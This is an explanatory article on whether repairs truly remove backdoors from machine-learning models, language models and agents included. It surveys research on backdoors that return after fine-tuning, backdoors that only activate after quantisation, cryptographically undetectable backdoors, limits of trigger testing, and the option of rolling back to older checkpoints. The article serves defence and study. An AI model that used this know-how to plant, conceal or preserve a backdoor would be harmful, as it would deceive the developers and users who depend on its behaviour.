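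If a repair has only suppressed a backdoor, the model should relearn it faster than a clean model would learn it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this on image classifiers by briefly training repaired models on data that included a few poisoned examples. Every practical repair method they tried had cut the attack success rate to a low level, but the backdoor always came back. For two of the best methods, the rate returned to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean models given the same training barely learned the backdoor, so the repaired models must have retained some of it.

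Later studies found the same problem with other repairs. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers repaired by three leading methods, and the attack's success rate mostly went back above 80%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that describes images in words. After repairs with two existing pruning methods, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high success rate.

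One kind of repair held in Min and colleagues' tests. When they trained the model on images containing the real trigger, with the correct labels, the backdoor stayed away even after the extra poisoned training. They explain this by looking at models part of the way between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones:

θ(*s*) = (1 − *s*) θ(repaired) + *s* θ(backdoored)

The model at *s* = 0 is the repaired one, and the model at *s* = 1 is the backdoored one. Training with the real trigger moved the weights further from the region where the backdoor works, so a short training run couldn't bring them back. This gives developers who know the trigger another reason to use it in the repair.

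Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, edits the weights. It compares how the suspect model's weights moved during fine-tuning with how the original model's weights move in a few steps of clean fine-tuning, then cancels the movement along directions found only in the suspect. OrthoPurify left at most 17% of that movement, while the other methods left at least 93%. OrthoPurify is designed to reduce this number, so the measurement isn't an independent test, but models repaired with it also relearned the backdoor more slowly. The comparison did not include a clean model, so it is unclear whether the repaired models relearned the backdoor as slowly as a model that had never had it would learn it.

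All these experiments used models that process images, and text-only models may behave differently. Sanderson and colleagues suspected that preference training had only deactivated their backdoor, but they failed to revive it in two language models. The danger also depends on who can train the model. A retailer that keeps its model private is at risk mainly if its next batch of training data contains more poison, but anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

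A developer who knows both the trigger and the planted answer can check, without further training, whether a backdoor has been suppressed rather than removed. In the earlier example, a backdoor worked on 95% of triggered prompts and 1% of others until later training lowered the general tendency towards the behaviour. After that training, the planted answer has a probability of 0.6% with the trigger and about 0.0003% without it. A test of 200 triggered prompts would find no failures more than a quarter of the time. But the developer could see from the model's probabilities that the trigger still makes the answer nearly 1,900 times as likely, a ratio that would be close to 1 if the backdoor were gone.

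### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose the planted behaviour never appears in *n* triggered trials. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 200 trials, *p* is about 1.5%. (The higher limit of 1.8% quoted for NEEDLE comes from a two-sided interval.) At 1.5%, an agent that meets the trigger 2,000 times a month could still misbehave about 30 times a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

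Testing whether a planted preference is gone takes a different calculation, because the right rate isn't zero. If a clean assistant names Brand A in 22% of its answers, the retailer wants to know whether the repaired one does too. With 200 answers from each model, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so a repaired assistant that still named Brand A 28% of the time could easily pass. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,500 answers from each.

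These limits apply only to the triggers in the test. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) repaired image classifiers until the known trigger worked no better than chance. They then searched for other patterns that pushed the activations in the same direction as that trigger, and found some that still produced the planted label more than 90% of the time. A standard search for misleading images did about as well, and such images can fool clean classifiers too, so some of these patterns may be ordinary weaknesses, like the jailbreaks that turned up in searches for triggers in language models.

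A defender who doesn't know the trigger might plant a practice backdoor and check whether the repair removes it, but this test can also mislead. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), researchers tried it on a retriever, a model that chooses documents for a search agent. The practice backdoor rose to 100% and fell to 0% as intended, while the original backdoor persisted. Removing a practice backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the repair also removed an unknown one.

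Developers also have to test the version of the model that customers will use. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that stay inactive until somebody quantises the model, so no prompt would reveal the behaviour in the full-precision version. Developers should therefore repeat their tests after each quantisation.

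Published success rates for repairs deserve similar caution. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% tested their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and hardly any tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked. When the reviewers tested some of the defences on harder images and against subtler attacks, many did substantially worse.

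### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors would pass any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the case where a customer hires a dishonest company to train a classifier. Its two constructions hide the backdoor from different kinds of tester.

One kind of backdoor can be planted in any classifier and responds only to inputs digitally signed with the attacker's secret key. A tester who can send inputs and read the outputs, but can't look inside the model, would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that such a backdoor can survive further training, so fine-tuning the model as a precaution might not help.

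The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and all the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but secretly chooses the random numbers that the program uses. The tester could tell the result from an honestly trained model only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and does not extend to large language models.

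Neither construction uses data poisoning, which the 2022 paper suggests would probably leave statistical traces. The 2022 results therefore matter most to someone who downloads a checkpoint from a stranger, since no set of tests can prove that such a model is clean. Kaneko's theorem on poisoning doesn't settle whether poisoning leaves such traces, because it doesn't cover detection or removal.

### When a defence is possible

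A defender who can't certify a whole model may still be able to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when this is possible by treating it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* that labels inputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks an input *x*\* to be the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces *f* with *f*\*, which gives a different label on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
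4. The defender gets either *f* with a random input, or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can use the model's own answers. Almost all of *f*\*'s labels are honest, so the defender can learn from them what the label for the suspicious input ought to be, and then check whether the model agrees. This works better the simpler the function is and the fewer inputs the attacker has changed. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly

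1 − constant × *d* × ε

until it reaches 50%, which is guessing. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible combination. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, *d* × ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one input in 1,000, the product is 1 and the guarantee may disappear.

A defender with realistic computing power can still win whenever an efficient program can learn that kind of function from examples. For decision trees, under some conditions, defence is even faster than learning. But Christiano and colleagues proved that, given certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of practical size. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so no general guarantee is likely to cover them. The proof concerns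 the worst case, in which the attacker designs the function directly, so a particular poisoned model could be much easier to defend.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each answer, but gets a random 15% of its sums wrong. To add 34 and 58 safely, pick a random number, say 71, and have the program do three other calculations:

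34 + 71 = 05

58 − 71 = 87

05 + 87 = 92

The random number cancels, so the result is right whenever all three steps are right. The procedure fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer therefore almost always gives 92, even if the program gets 34 + 58 wrong when asked directly.

A similar trick works on a model when the correct outputs follow a suitable pattern. If they are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can query the model at two random points on a line through the suspicious input, extrapolate from the outputs, repeat this and take the median, without querying the suspicious input itself. An attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs can't control which points are chosen. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas training a new linear model would take more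 examples for each extra variable. However, the basic version magnifies errors in the model's outputs in proportion to the number of variables.

The 2024 paper also covers polynomial functions and "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. For Fourier-heavy functions, the method can produce a complete clean model. In each case, removal counts as successful only if the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, so a defender can then trust the result without testing any triggers.

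The guarantee depends on the true answers having the assumed form, and nobody knows a comparable formula for good answers to open-ended questions. A retailer can't correct a router recommendation by extrapolating from two random ones. The method also has to take less computation than training a new model, or the defender might as well train one.

### Going back or starting again

If a developer can't show that a repair worked, it can return to a checkpoint from before the poison entered, much as OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version. The checkpoint must predate the poison because further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) trained backdoored agents further on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another.

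A developer who knows the trigger can test saved checkpoints to see when the behaviour first appeared. This can give too late a date, because a backdoor planted in pretraining may barely work until clean fine-tuning strengthens it. A record of when each batch of data entered training is more reliable.

The cost depends on how far back the developer has to go. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

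operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For a model with 70 billion weights, the rule gives:

| Remedy | Assumed training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A short repair | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Repeating a fine-tuning run | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Repeating the last tenth of pretraining | 1.5 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Repeating all of pretraining | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The repair takes about 1.5 million times less computation than full pretraining. It would take about three hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Pretraining would take 500 years on the same chip, or 18 days on 10,000 of them. After repeating any part of pretraining, the developer also has to redo the post-training.

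Testing can take as much computation as the repair. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token. Detecting a slant that affects one question in 100 requires 59,000 answers. If each answer had 500 tokens, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations to generate them all. The tester also needs the same number of answers from a clean model.

Retraining helps only if the developer has identified enough of the poison, as Li and colleagues had, or has clean new data. A developer that can't find any of the poison has to replace every source it doesn't trust.

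A company that only uses a model can switch to another one, which is often the easiest choice. But the new model may have learned from the same web pages, so the company should run the same tests on it. Shared web pages are probably how "vegetative electron microscopy" got into models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The remaining option is to keep the model and limit the damage it can do. An agent with no access to payments can't transfer money, and one that can contact only approved servers can't send data to an attacker. For riskier actions, the operator can require a person's approval. These limits work even if nobody knows the trigger. They are less useful against biased advice, because giving advice is the assistant's job. The retailer could have ordinary software choose the routers by price, range and stock, and use the model only to explain the choice, although the explanation could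 still be slanted.

### What official guidance asks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is the main US federal reference on these attacks. It sets out standard terms, types of attack and ways to reduce the risks. According to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST published it on 24 March 2025 for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. NIST posted a corrected version on 1 April and in June noted another error, to be fixed in a later revision. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary.

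Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or credit decisions. A shopping assistant would not normally be one. The article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pre-trained components. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for many of them, so developers need to check which date applies to their system. Article 15 does not specify a test for removal or a maximum attack success rate, so developers must decide, and if necessary defend, how much evidence is enough.
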